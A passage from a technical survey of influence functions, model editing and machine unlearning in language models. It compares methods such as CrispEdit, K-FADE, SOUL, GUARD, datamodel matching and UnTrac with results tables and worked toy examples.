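\Delta_{\text{edit}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Delta_{\text{removal}}=\frac1n\begin{pmatrix}-0.25&-1\\0.0625&0.25\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Every row in both matrices is a multiple of $(0.25,1)$. Replacing $G$ with the identity matrix would quadruple the second row of the removal and leave the edit unchanged.

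An influence score comes from the same calculation. For a query with input $a_q$ and output gradient $\delta_q$, the removal changes the loss by

$$
\frac1n\,(\delta_q^\top G^{-1}\delta)\,(a_q^\top A^{-1}a).
$$

The second bracket also appeared in the formula for ripple effects, where it determined how much an edit changes the output for another key. In this simplified setting, an edit therefore most affects other inputs that a training example with the same key could also influence strongly.

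All of this is derived mathematically, not found by experiment, and it assumes that only one layer changes, that K-FAC holds, that the preserved loss is at a minimum, and that both $A$ and $G$ have inverses. Kwon and colleagues state that the edit formula is the only optimum even when $G$ has zero eigenvalues, but in that case other changes can do equally little damage. Adding damping to the whole product $G\otimes A$ makes the edit depend on $G$, and the removal then generally no longer has rank one.

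Real documents break it too, because each contains many tokens and its gradient is a sum of terms $\delta a^\top$, one for each position. Removing Vanholt's twelve documents would therefore change $W$ through every kind of input they contain, including sentences unrelated to her birthplace. The K-FAC assumption is also a weak point. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared the usual approximations in influence functions and found that the Kronecker factorisation caused the largest loss of accuracy. Correcting the eigenvalues, as EK-FAC does, reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

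### The choice of text to protect

Because $G$ drops out, an editor like ROME relies only on $A$ for information about the behaviour it should preserve. (MEMIT's formula does not meet its targets exactly, so $G$ would matter there, but the method omits it by design.) The text used to estimate $A$ therefore determines which abilities the formula protects. Kwon and colleagues tested this by making 2,000 MEMIT edits to an OLMo-2 model. With $A$ estimated from Wikipedia, the edited model solved 35.2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 14.0% of the programming tasks in HumanEval. With $A$ estimated from the model's own pretraining mixture, it solved 48.5% and 23.8%, although the edits were slightly less successful.

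Developers often can't obtain the pretraining data, and later training changes the model's activations anyway. Kwon and colleagues therefore have the model generate the text, starting each passage from a random token. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in batches, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K with the generated text and 10.9% with Wikipedia text.

### Editing along flat directions

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, use both K-FAC factors to constrain an edit. Their method fine-tunes the model on the new answers but removes the high-curvature part of each gradient:

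1. Before any editing, it estimates $A$ and $G$ for five feed-forward layers from Wikipedia text and finds their eigenvectors.
2. At each training step, it rewrites the edit's gradient in terms of pairs of eigenvectors, one from $G$ and one from $A$.
3. The curvature of each pair is the product of the two eigenvalues. The method deletes the gradient's component wherever this product exceeds a threshold.
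4. It converts the remaining gradient back and takes a step.

Unlike AlphaEdit, which uses only $A$, CrispEdit can allow a change in the layer's outputs on the sampled text if the change barely affects the loss. Ikram and colleagues prove that, when both methods use exactly flat directions, every change AlphaEdit allows in a layer is also flat for the loss. They describe AlphaEdit's set of allowed changes as strictly smaller, but the proof does not rule out that the two sets are equal.

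They also drop the assumption that the preserved loss is at a minimum. They measure damage with a Bregman divergence, which is the rise in loss minus the first-order effect of changing the model's outputs. Its second-order approximation uses exactly the Gauss–Newton Hessian, even if training stopped early.

The table compares the two editors after 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Ikram and colleagues used the realistic scoring from *The Mirage of Model Editing* and asked each question with and without a short instruction to answer it.

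| Edits from | Method | Correct, with instruction | Correct, question alone | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unedited model | – | – | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| zsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% |
| zsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 76.0% |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 50.5% | 47.4% | 37.5% |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4% | 38.4% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9% | 73.9% | 58.5% | 58.0% |
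| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0% | 28.4% | 69.3% | 74.0% |

CrispEdit preserved general abilities much better, and with the curvature already stored, it took about four minutes to make the zsRE edits, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours. CrispEdit's edits were less reliable without the instruction, though, and AlphaEdit did better in that setting on two of the three datasets. The comparison measures damage with general benchmarks, on 200 questions each, and doesn't test facts about neighbouring subjects.

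CrispEdit's GSM8K scores also suggest that estimating curvature from Wikipedia only partly explains the damage that Kwon and colleagues found. Ikram and colleagues used Wikipedia too, and their model's mathematics did not suffer. However, the two studies used different models, layers and numbers of edits, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes.

Ikram and colleagues provide more direct evidence for including $G$. They trained an image classifier, small enough that they could calculate its exact Hessian, on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing while restricting the updates to flat directions. K-FAC balanced the old and new tasks nearly as well as the Gauss–Newton Hessian, but the input factor alone did clearly worse.

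### What the flat directions contain

CrispEdit treats flat directions as safe places to store new facts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) found that some of a model's existing knowledge depends on these directions. Each memorised passage produces sharp curvature in a different direction, so these directions look flat when curvature is averaged over a large sample of text, while directions that many inputs share stay curved.

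Merullo and colleagues used this to remove memorised text without a forget set. They estimated $G$ and $A$ for OLMo-2 models from about 20 million tokens. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ those of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$. Any weight matrix is then a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$
W=\sum_{i,j}(u_i^\top Wv_j)\,u_iv_j^\top,
$$

and the curvature of each piece is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Starting with the most curved pieces, they kept enough to account for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. In the seven-billion-parameter model, they did this to two matrices in each of three layers.

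This model completed 99.9% of the memorised test passages from its training data word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. For a separate set of famous quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. With Balanced Subnet, an unlearning method that trains on examples of memorised text, the shares were 6.0% for the passages and 60.0% for the quotations. The curvature edit raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8, a slightly smaller increase than Balanced Subnet caused.

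The curvature calculation added little on this model. Deleting the smallest components of an ordinary singular value decomposition, which takes no data to compute, gave 3.0% and 17.5% with a perplexity of 22.5. On the one-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the quotations (27.7% against 39.6%). Both methods needed some known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the text is fully gone, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

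The edit also affected abilities it was not meant to change. The edited model's scores were 95% to 106% of the original's on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions without a source text and 66% to 74% on mathematics. Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model on questions about companies' chief executives, but hardly changed on questions about countries' largest cities.

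Any editor that measures damage by average curvature can overwrite a rare fact and measure almost no damage, because a fact that appears in one passage in a million adds almost nothing to $A$ or $G$. Deleting flat components is much more drastic than adding a small update to them, and the benchmarks in the CrispEdit study would probably not detect the loss of a few rare facts.

### Second-order optimisers for unlearning

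The removal update can also serve as one step of an unlearning procedure. *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the influence formula's single step, $H^{-1}$ times the gradient on the forget set, has the same form as a step of Newton's method in reverse. Because a single step relies on a rough approximation, *SOUL* takes many smaller ones, some to raise the loss on the forget set and others to lower it on the retain set. It takes these steps with the optimiser Sophia, which divides each parameter's gradient by an estimate of that parameter's curvature and limits the size of the result. Sophia therefore uses only the diagonal of the Hessian and ignores interactions between parameters, which K-FAC partly captures.

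This optimiser works with any fine-tuning loss. Jia and colleagues tested it with several losses on TOFU, using LLaMA2-7B and a forget set of 20 authors. The last column gives a membership inference score, where 0.5 means the test cannot distinguish forgotten text from unseen text.

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten authors | Accuracy on retained authors | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.3% | 85.8% | 0.79 |
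| Gradient difference | 72.8% | 76.5% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference with SOUL | 10.3% | 72.3% | 0.22 |
| NPO | 16.0% | 80.8% | 0.31 |
| NPO with SOUL | 16.0% | 81.3% | 0.23 |

SOUL greatly increased forgetting with gradient difference but had little effect on NPO. Part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline, since gradient difference produced almost complete forgetting when Dorna and colleagues tuned it for *OpenUnlearning*. Jia and colleagues also count a lower membership score as better, but a score of 0.22 indicates too much forgetting when retraining is the standard. In one of their examples, the model that used gradient difference with SOUL answered a question about a forgotten author with a row of opening brackets.

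Two later methods build on SOUL. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) restricts SOUL's feed-forward updates to the neurons that contribute most to answers about the forget set. With LLaMA2-7B, this raised accuracy on retained authors from 72.3% to 78.0%, but also doubled accuracy on forgotten authors, to 20%. With OLMo-1B, the model forgot more and retained slightly less. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Kudelya and Shirnin, 2025) applies a diagonal influence step and then Sophia. It does not test the two parts separately, and all three of its settings received the lowest possible score for membership inference.

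McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, replace the diagonal with K-FAC or EK-FAC. Their method, K-FADE, raises the loss on the forget set as much as possible while limiting how far the model's predictions on retained text may move. The solution is proportional to $H^{-1}$ times the forget-set gradient, with the Gauss–Newton Hessian in place of $H$. They also derive this direction by approximating the effect of retraining, so one update can both suppress knowledge and imitate a retrained model. Neither derivation comes with a guarantee for neural networks.

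McKinney and colleagues tested suppression on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, taking eight steps and recalculating the curvature before each one. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.7% to 27.7%, about the same as with RMU. MMLU fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. K-FADE had smaller side effects than RMU on 30,000 ordinary instructions, where the average divergence between the new and old predictions was 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU. But like RMU, K-FADE made the model produce gibberish on some topics close to the forget set, such as virology.

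In a preliminary test, they also found that their own version of SOUL lost considerably more general knowledge than the other methods at the same level of suppression on WMDP. On TOFU, a single K-FADE step gave a better combination of forget quality and usefulness than the methods they compared it with. They estimated the curvature from the retain set alone because including the forget set generally increased the side effects.

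*Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) brings unlearning even closer in form to an edit. It treats forgetting as a set of constraints and uses K-FAC to calculate the smallest correction that meets them in a local approximation of the model. A second stage then reduces the remaining changes to the model's predictions while maintaining the constraints.

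## Can influence estimates drive unlearning, and can unlearning measure influence?

The influence formula estimates how much a model's parameters would change if it were trained without a given example, so the simplest way to unlearn the example is to change them by that amount. In the earlier case, with the training numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, deleting the 10 this way moves the parameter from 4 to 2.5, while retraining without it gives 2.

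### A step that uses only the retained data

The Newton step mentioned earlier closes this gap by leaving the forgotten examples out of the Hessian. Let $F$ be the forget set, $R$ the retain set and $H_R$ the sum of the Hessians of the retained examples. The corrected step is

$$
\theta^-=\hat\theta+H_R^{-1}\sum_{z\in F}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).
$$

This is one step of Newton's method on the retained data. At $\hat\theta$ the gradients of the training examples sum to zero, so the retained gradients sum to minus the sum over the forget set. Deleting the number 10, whose gradient is $-6$, leaves $H_R = 3$, so the step gives $4-6/3=2$, the same as retraining. The step also works for groups. Deleting both 3 and 10 gives $4-5/2=1.5$, which also matches retraining, whereas adding up the ordinary influence estimates gave 2.75.

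The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic and so has constant curvature. Suppose instead that the loss on each number is $e^\theta-z\theta$, which makes $e^\theta$ equal to the mean of the data at the minimum. Training on all four numbers gives $e^\theta=4$, and retraining without the 10 gives 2. The Newton step gives about 2.43 because the curvature changes with $\theta$, and the gradient on the retained data is then about 1.28, not zero.

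That leftover gradient contains information about the deleted number. If the fourth number had been 6 instead of 10, retraining without it would still give 2, but the Newton step would give about 2.15. Anyone who knew the other three numbers and the procedure could work out the deleted number from the result.

### Certified removal

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) combines the Newton step with a way to hide this leftover information. Its guarantee has the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ form given earlier for approximate unlearning.

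To get this guarantee, the developer has to add a random linear term $b\cdot\theta$ to the loss before training. If the Newton step leaves a gradient $g$ on this altered loss, the resulting model exactly minimizes the loss with $b-g$ in place of $b$. When the values of $b$ are spread widely compared with the size of $g$, an observer can hardly tell whether a model was trained with $b-g$ from the start or trained with $b$ and then put through removal. So $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ depend on the accuracy of the Newton step and on the distribution of $b$. More randomness gives a stronger guarantee but moves the model further from the best fit to its data.

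The argument needs a strongly convex loss, meaning one whose upward curvature is at least some fixed $\lambda > 0$ everywhere and in every direction. Such a loss has only one minimum, so there is a single correct answer for the retained data. The distance from the parameters to that minimum is at most the length of the gradient divided by $\lambda$, so a small gradient proves that they are close to it. Linear models with a suitable penalty on large parameters have a strongly convex loss.

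A large network that fits all its training data already has a gradient close to zero on the retain set before any unlearning, so a small gradient is no evidence that the forget set's influence has been removed. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) add in *Attribute-to-Delete* that further training on the retain set barely changes such a network's predictions on the forget set. They also say that the methods that do offer guarantees for large networks tend to reduce accuracy significantly or require major changes to training. The influence-style steps applied to language models, such as K-FADE, have no guarantee.

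### The missing targets

Since continued training on the retain set does so little, most methods for neural networks raise the loss on the forget set directly. But the loss should rise only to the level it would have in a retrained model, which nobody knows without retraining. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem.

The right loss after unlearning differs from document to document. One of the twelve documents about Petra Vanholt might consist mostly of a publisher's standard notice that also appears in thousands of retained documents. A retrained model would predict this text almost as well as the original model does, so the document's loss should hardly rise. Another document might contain an anecdote that appears nowhere else, so its loss should rise a lot. Loss should also rise on some retained documents, such as an article that resembles the deleted ones. Gradient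 ascent has no endpoint for any of these documents, and NPO slows down according to the original model's predictions, not a retrained model's.

Georgiev and colleagues showed the effect in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They recorded the range of outputs that many retrained models gave for each forgotten image, then tracked how well the outputs of SCRUB, a popular unlearning method, fitted that range. The outputs for different images reached the range at different times, and many then moved past it. At any stopping point, SCRUB had therefore forgotten some images too much and others too little.

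### Datamodel matching

Attribution methods that predict the outcome of retraining can supply the missing targets. The method that Georgiev and colleagues built on this idea, datamodel matching, works in two steps:

1. For every example in the forget set and a sample of the retain set, a datamodel predicts what a retrained model would output.
2. Fine-tuning then changes the original model until its outputs match these predictions.

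With a linear datamodel, the prediction is a subtraction. Let $f_x(\theta)$ be the trained model's output on input $x$, and let $\beta_i(x)$ be the datamodel's estimate of how much training example $i$ adds to that output. The target is

$$
h(x)=f_x(\theta)-\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x),
$$

and fine-tuning minimises the squared difference between the model's output and $h(x)$. Suppose the trained model gives "Trieste" a score of 3.0 and each of the twelve documents has a weight of 0.2. The target is then $3.0-2.4=0.6$. If fine-tuning pushes the score down to 0.4, the squared difference pulls it back up, so there is no need to stop at exactly the right moment.

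Georgiev and colleagues first tested the second step alone, using the true outputs of retrained models as targets. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photographs. For each image, they compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Fine-tuning closely matched the retrained models with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. A model trained from scratch needed more than 60% of a full training run to do as well on the forget set. The fine-tuning sample needed to include only about 4% of the retain set, because the changes carried over to images outside the sample.

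Predicted targets worked nearly as well as true ones, and the method did not reduce accuracy on retained or new images. Several earlier methods scored worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. The largest remaining errors were on a minority of retained images, possibly because fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting to them.

A linear regression experiment by Georgiev and colleagues helps explain why targets for the forgotten examples matter so much. The model had 400 parameters and 100 training examples, five of which they deleted. Less than 0.01% of the change that retraining would make lay in directions that the retained examples covered, so matching the retrained model's outputs on those examples alone achieved almost nothing. Gradient ascent on the forgotten examples at first moved quickly towards the retrained model, then went past it and diverged. Matching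 outputs on both the retained and forgotten examples converged. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding that memorised passages in language models depended on directions in which the loss looks flat when averaged over other text.

### The cost of predicting the targets

The 5% figure excludes the computation needed to fit the datamodels, for which Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They treat this as one-time work because the same datamodels can serve many deletion requests, but a developer who receives only a few would do better to retrain. As the number of models grew, the quality of unlearning levelled off, even though the datamodels' accuracy on random subsets kept improving. TRAK used a thousandth of the computation and gave poorer targets, but the unlearned models were still clearly better than those from earlier methods.

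All these results come from image classifiers with few classes. Each class needs its own prediction, so Georgiev and colleagues expected that extending the method directly to language models would take too much computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single 1,000-token document would require 50 million predictions.

The attribution methods are also less reliable on language models. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing in Ilyas and Engstrom's fine-tuning test, so the targets they produce might be useless. MAGIC was accurate in that test, but for one deletion request, retraining would take less computation than using MAGIC to find a single target.

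Documents that repeat each other, like the twelve about Vanholt, are also a problem, because a method that estimates the effect of removing one document at a time could give each of them a weight near zero. The target for "Trieste" would then stay near 3.0, and fine-tuning would not remove the answer. Datamodels fitted on random halves of the data would do little better, because only about one subset in 4,096 would lack all twelve documents. In their image experiments, Georgiev and colleagues found that targets for groups of related examples have to include the examples' effects on one another, not just each example's effect on itself.

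### Weights that protect retained knowledge

A less ambitious use of influence is to decide how strongly to unlearn each example. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, tested this on language models. Their method reduces the weight of forgotten examples whose removal would do the most damage elsewhere. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on forgotten example $i$ and $\bar g_R$ the average gradient on the retain set. The score and the weight are

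$$
a_i=\bar g_R^\top g_i,\qquad
\omega_i=n_F\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in F}e^{-a_j/\tau}},
$$

where $n_F$ is the number of forgotten examples and $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. If a forget set had two examples with scores of 0 and 0.03, the paper's setting of $\tau=0.03$ would give them weights of about 1.46 and 0.54. GUARD calculates the weights once, then runs an ordinary method such as gradient ascent or NPO with them.

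The score is an influence estimate without the Hessian. Niu and colleagues show that it differs from the full estimate by a rescaling and an error that depends on how much the curvature varies between directions. This error could be large in language models, where curvature varies a great deal, but the weights still helped in practice. The table shows how much the answers of LLaMA-2-7B overlapped with the correct ones when the task was to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU.

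| Method | Overlap on retained authors | Overlap on forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Gradient ascent with GUARD | 22.4% | 2.1% |
| Gradient difference | 47.2% | 0.4% |
| Gradient difference with GUARD | 60.3% | 1.0% |
| NPO | 78.5% | 35.2% |
| NPO with GUARD | 89.3% | 33.8% |
| RMU | 84.5% | 33.5% |

Adding GUARD to NPO preserved much more knowledge at about the same level of forgetting. NPO alone lost 0.32 points of overlap on the retained authors for each point lost on the forgotten ones. With GUARD, the loss fell to 0.14 points, or 0.18 when Niu and colleagues used only a fifth of the retain set to calculate the weights. Gradient ascent still destroyed most of the model's knowledge of the retained authors, even with GUARD's weights.

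GUARD can only help if the forgotten examples differ. Niu and colleagues prove that, for one small step of gradient ascent, the benefit to the retain set grows with the variance of the scores. If all the scores are equal, every weight is 1 and GUARD has no effect, so it would help very little with twelve near-identical documents about Vanholt.

Giving less weight to examples that resemble retained data is reasonable if the goal is to match a retrained model, since that model would still predict such examples fairly well. But the weights only divide the unlearning effort among examples and do not determine how far the loss on each should rise. In a different TOFU test, described earlier, a retrained model's answers had a 39% overlap on the forgotten authors, so an overlap of 1% or 2% probably indicates far too much forgetting.

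### Weights that target the forget set

Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, propose nearly the opposite rule. Their method gives more weight to the examples that contribute most to the model's fit on the forget set, because the model has learned those most thoroughly. It scores examples using the influence formula, with the whole forget set as the query. To save computation, it calculates the scores for the last layer only, with a Hessian estimated from the forget set. It then applies gradient ascent to that layer, with weights based on the positive scores. A developer who no longer has the retain set can therefore still use the method.

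On CIFAR-10 classifiers that had to forget a whole class, IMU kept 98.9% accuracy on the retained images, compared with 91.6% for NPO and 75.9% for gradient ascent. All three brought accuracy on the forgotten class below 1%. Much of the advantage over gradient ascent seems to come from changing only the last layer. When IMU updated every layer, accuracy on the retained images fell to 63.5%. The influence scores also helped. Weighting examples by their loss instead, with the other settings unchanged, gave 94.4%, compared with 98.6% for influence in the same test.

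Forgetting a random tenth of the images is a harder test for IMU. A classifier retrained without these images still recognised 94.3% of them, because it could generalise from the others. The original model recognised 99.5%, and IMU only reduced this to 98.6%, so estimating which examples matter most was not enough to get the amount of forgetting right.

The one result on a large language model is mixed. Fan, Liang and colleagues tested IMU on Llama-3.2-3B, using TOFU with 5% of its authors to be forgotten. IMU scored 0.33 for usefulness, compared with 0.28 for NPO and 0.35 for SimNPO, and its answers about the forgotten authors overlapped slightly less with the original answers than SimNPO's did. But on PrivLeak, the membership inference score from MUSE, IMU got −83 and SimNPO got −12, so the forgotten text still looked like training data after IMU. This may be because IMU leaves all the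 earlier layers unchanged.

### Skipping the data that hardly mattered

A developer might not need to unlearn examples that had almost no influence on the model. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) first checked whether such examples exist. They ranked training examples by estimated influence, retrained without the lowest-ranked ones and measured accuracy on the omitted examples. With the best ranking method, they could omit about 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 with negligible loss of accuracy. The same was true of about 8,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short articles, with a classifier built on the language model BERT.

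They then ran leading algorithms from a 2023 unlearning competition on image classifiers, after first dropping low-influence examples from both the forget set and the retain set. This cut the running time of unlearning by up to about half with little change in accuracy. Dropping forget-set images that ranked in the bottom 60% of the training data also barely changed the accuracy of membership inference, which went from 50.9% to 50.7% for the highest-placed algorithm, where guessing would give 50%. Computing the influence scores takes additional time, although a simpler ranking, based on gradients recorded during training, takes almost none.

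Kleiman and colleagues tested unlearning only on images, and their approach is riskier for facts in text. A developer who skipped all twelve of Vanholt's documents because each had a low score would leave the model unchanged. An average attack accuracy near 50% is also weak evidence about individual examples, and the owner of a skipped document may want that particular document removed.

### Unlearning as a way to measure influence

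Unlearning can also be used to measure influence. Attribution is meant to predict how a model would behave without certain data, and unlearning is meant to produce that model. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, used unlearning to measure the influence of whole training datasets. Their method, UnTrac, applies gradient ascent to one dataset and records how much the loss on a test set rises. It then repeats this for the next dataset, starting again from the original model.

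This takes one unlearning run per dataset. A faster version, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test set once and records how much the loss rises on each training dataset. For one small step, the two versions give the same result, because both loss changes equal the step size times the product of the same two gradients. In the four-number example, with the number 5 as the query, the gradients for 10 and 5 are $-6$ and $-1$, so a step of size $\eta$ that unlearns either number raises the loss on the other by about $6\eta$. Over many steps, the two versions can give different results.

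Gradient ascent may damage more than its target. If unlearning a dataset stops a model from writing numbers, the loss will rise on every test with numerical answers, and the dataset will look more influential than it was. Isonuma and Titov tested for this by fine-tuning T5-XL, a language model with three billion parameters, on four small datasets. Each dataset paired a relevant or irrelevant task with an answer format that either matched the test's or differed from it. UnTrac ranked the two datasets with the relevant task above the other two, as retraining did. The answer format distorted the results of several existing methods.

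To test influence estimates on pretraining data, they trained OPT-125M, a small language model, on eight text collections, then retrained it leaving out one collection at a time. The table shows the correlation between estimated and actual influence on three test sets of toxic, biased and false statements. "Inverse Hessian" refers to an influence function with a low-rank approximation of the Hessian.

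| Method | Toxic, equal sizes | Biased, equal sizes | False, equal sizes | Toxic, unequal sizes | Biased, unequal sizes | False, unequal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Inverse Hessian | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
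| Gradient similarity | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.52 |

Only the two unlearning methods had a positive correlation in every column, but most of their correlations are moderate, and all are based on only eight collections. Isonuma and Titov chose their settings using the toxic test set, so the results there may be somewhat inflated. UnTrac's correlation on that test set also depended heavily on the optimiser. It was 0.42 with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, and −0.15 with plain gradient steps.

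### Image generators

The same idea has matched retraining more closely in image generators. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For each group of training images, GUDA makes a copy of the model that has unlearned that group. It then scores the group's influence on a generated image by how much less likely the image is under the copy than under the original, using a standard lower bound on the log-probability. The copies can be reused, so each new image requires only new scores.

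Unlike UnTrac, GUDA does not use gradient ascent. It trains the CIFAR-10 model to treat noisy versions of forgotten images as if they had come from similar retained images. The full objective has the same expected value as the objective for training on the retain set alone, but the practical version simplifies it.

Murata and colleagues compared GUDA with ten models, each retrained without one class, on 2,048 images from the CIFAR-10 model. GUDA picked the same most influential class as retraining for 72.7% of the images, and took about two hours compared with 208 for retraining. DAS, a gradient-based attribution method, agreed with retraining for 71.6% but took 35 hours. Choosing the class whose images looked most similar agreed for 66.2% and took less than a minute. Similarity alone can therefore achieve much of GUDA's agreement with retraining on this dataset, without estimating the effect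 of removing any class.

The gap was wider for artistic styles. With 16 possible styles, GUDA agreed with retraining on the most influential one for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity. GUDA saved less time here, taking about 9 hours while retraining took 46, because "retraining" meant fine-tuning an existing model. On both datasets, GUDA was much worse at ordering all the groups than at finding the top one, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24.

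### When each field checks the other

Using attribution to test unlearning, or unlearning to test attribution, can mislead, because both can give the same wrong answer. In the four-number example, the ordinary influence formula predicts that the parameter would be 2.5 without the 10. A developer who unlearns the 10 with that formula also gets 2.5, so each result seems to confirm the other, but retraining without the 10 gives 2.

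The overlap extends beyond this toy case. Isonuma and Titov show that UnTrac reduces to an influence function if it takes a single Newton step on all the data at once and estimates the change in loss to first order. With an ordinary gradient step instead, it reduces to gradient similarity. Similarly, datamodel matching takes its targets from an attribution method, so evaluating the result with the same datamodels would make it look good even where the targets were wrong.

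Attribution scores from unlearning also depend on the unlearning method. When Murata and colleagues replaced GUDA's forgetting procedure with that of an older method, ESD, agreement with retraining on CIFAR-10 fell from 72.7% to 61.9%. The training data and original model were the same, so the difference came entirely from the procedure. These scores therefore reflect both the influence of the data and the side effects of removing it.

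Georgiev and colleagues, Isonuma and Titov, and Murata and colleagues all avoided this circularity by comparing their results with retrained models. They could retrain because their models were small or, in the test on artistic styles, because they only had to repeat a round of fine-tuning. For a large language model trained from scratch, a developer would have to choose the settings without that comparison. The sign of UnTrac's correlation with retraining depended on the optimiser, and the scores alone would not have been enough to tell which optimiser was right.

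## Do the documents that taught a fact coincide with those that state it?

Model editing works on facts, while influence functions and strict unlearning work on documents, so combining them requires matching facts to documents. To remove a fact through unlearning, for example, a developer first has to decide which documents belong in the forget set. Including every document that states the fact may not be enough, because the model may have learned it partly from other text.

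### Tracing a fact to its sources

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) used the name fact tracing for the problem of finding the training examples that taught a model to make a particular factual statement. To test tracing methods on facts with known sources, they fine-tuned mT5, a pretrained language model, on sentences from Wikipedia, then selected facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They counted the fine-tuning sentences that express such a fact as its true sources.

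Each method then ranked sentences for each fact. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a true source always comes first and 0.5 if the highest true source always comes second. BM25 is a keyword search that doesn't use the model. It counts the words that a sentence shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It scored 0.78, while TracIn, which compares gradients, scored between 0.49 and 0.62, depending on which checkpoints it used. TracIn also had the easier task, because it only had to pick out the true sources from about 300 other sentences, while BM25 searched the whole set.

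The order reversed when Akyürek and colleagues used invented facts, with TracIn scoring 1.00 and BM25 0.88. The entities had names such as "entity-4", which might appear in other sentences as "IV-entity", so a question and its sources often had few words in common. Invented facts also avoid two problems with real ones. mT5 had already seen Wikipedia during pretraining, so fine-tuning may have had little left to teach it about some facts. A model can also infer real facts from related ones. For example, it might learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu. The benchmark would mostly not count such a sentence as a source.

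### Text that states a fact and text that moves the model

TRAK scored 0.42 on the Wikipedia facts, well below BM25, but Park and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was wrong about which sentences mattered. To test this, they took 50 questions that a small version of mT5 answered correctly after fine-tuning, then repeated the fine-tuning without some of the Wikipedia abstracts. Accuracy fell by 34% without the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest, by 10% without BM25's choices, and by only 12% without the abstracts that stated the facts.

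Errors in the benchmark's labels could explain part of this result. Park and colleagues also suggest that the model combined facts, for instance learning that the largest pyramid is in Egypt from one text that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. Or it may have learned a pattern, such as "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian", and applied it to Korea. They therefore distinguish fact tracing, which looks for text that supports a statement, from behaviour tracing, which looks for text that caused the model to produce it. A search engine can do fact tracing without access to the model. However, their experiment removed text only from fine-tuning. If pretraining on Wikipedia had already brought the model close to the right answers, removing the abstracts that stated them would have had less effect than in a model that had never seen the facts.

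Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended the comparison to pretraining, using an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 365 million passages of web text. For 5,415 facts, they compared their method TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a neural network that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so they used a substitute called a tail-patch. They trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

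The table shows how often at least one of a method's top ten texts stated the fact, and the average rise in probability from those ten. The methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in one test and all the web passages in the other.

| Method | Wikipedia: fact stated in top ten | Wikipedia: rise in probability | Web text: fact stated in top ten | Web text: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
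| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31% | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% | 51.5% | 2.11% |

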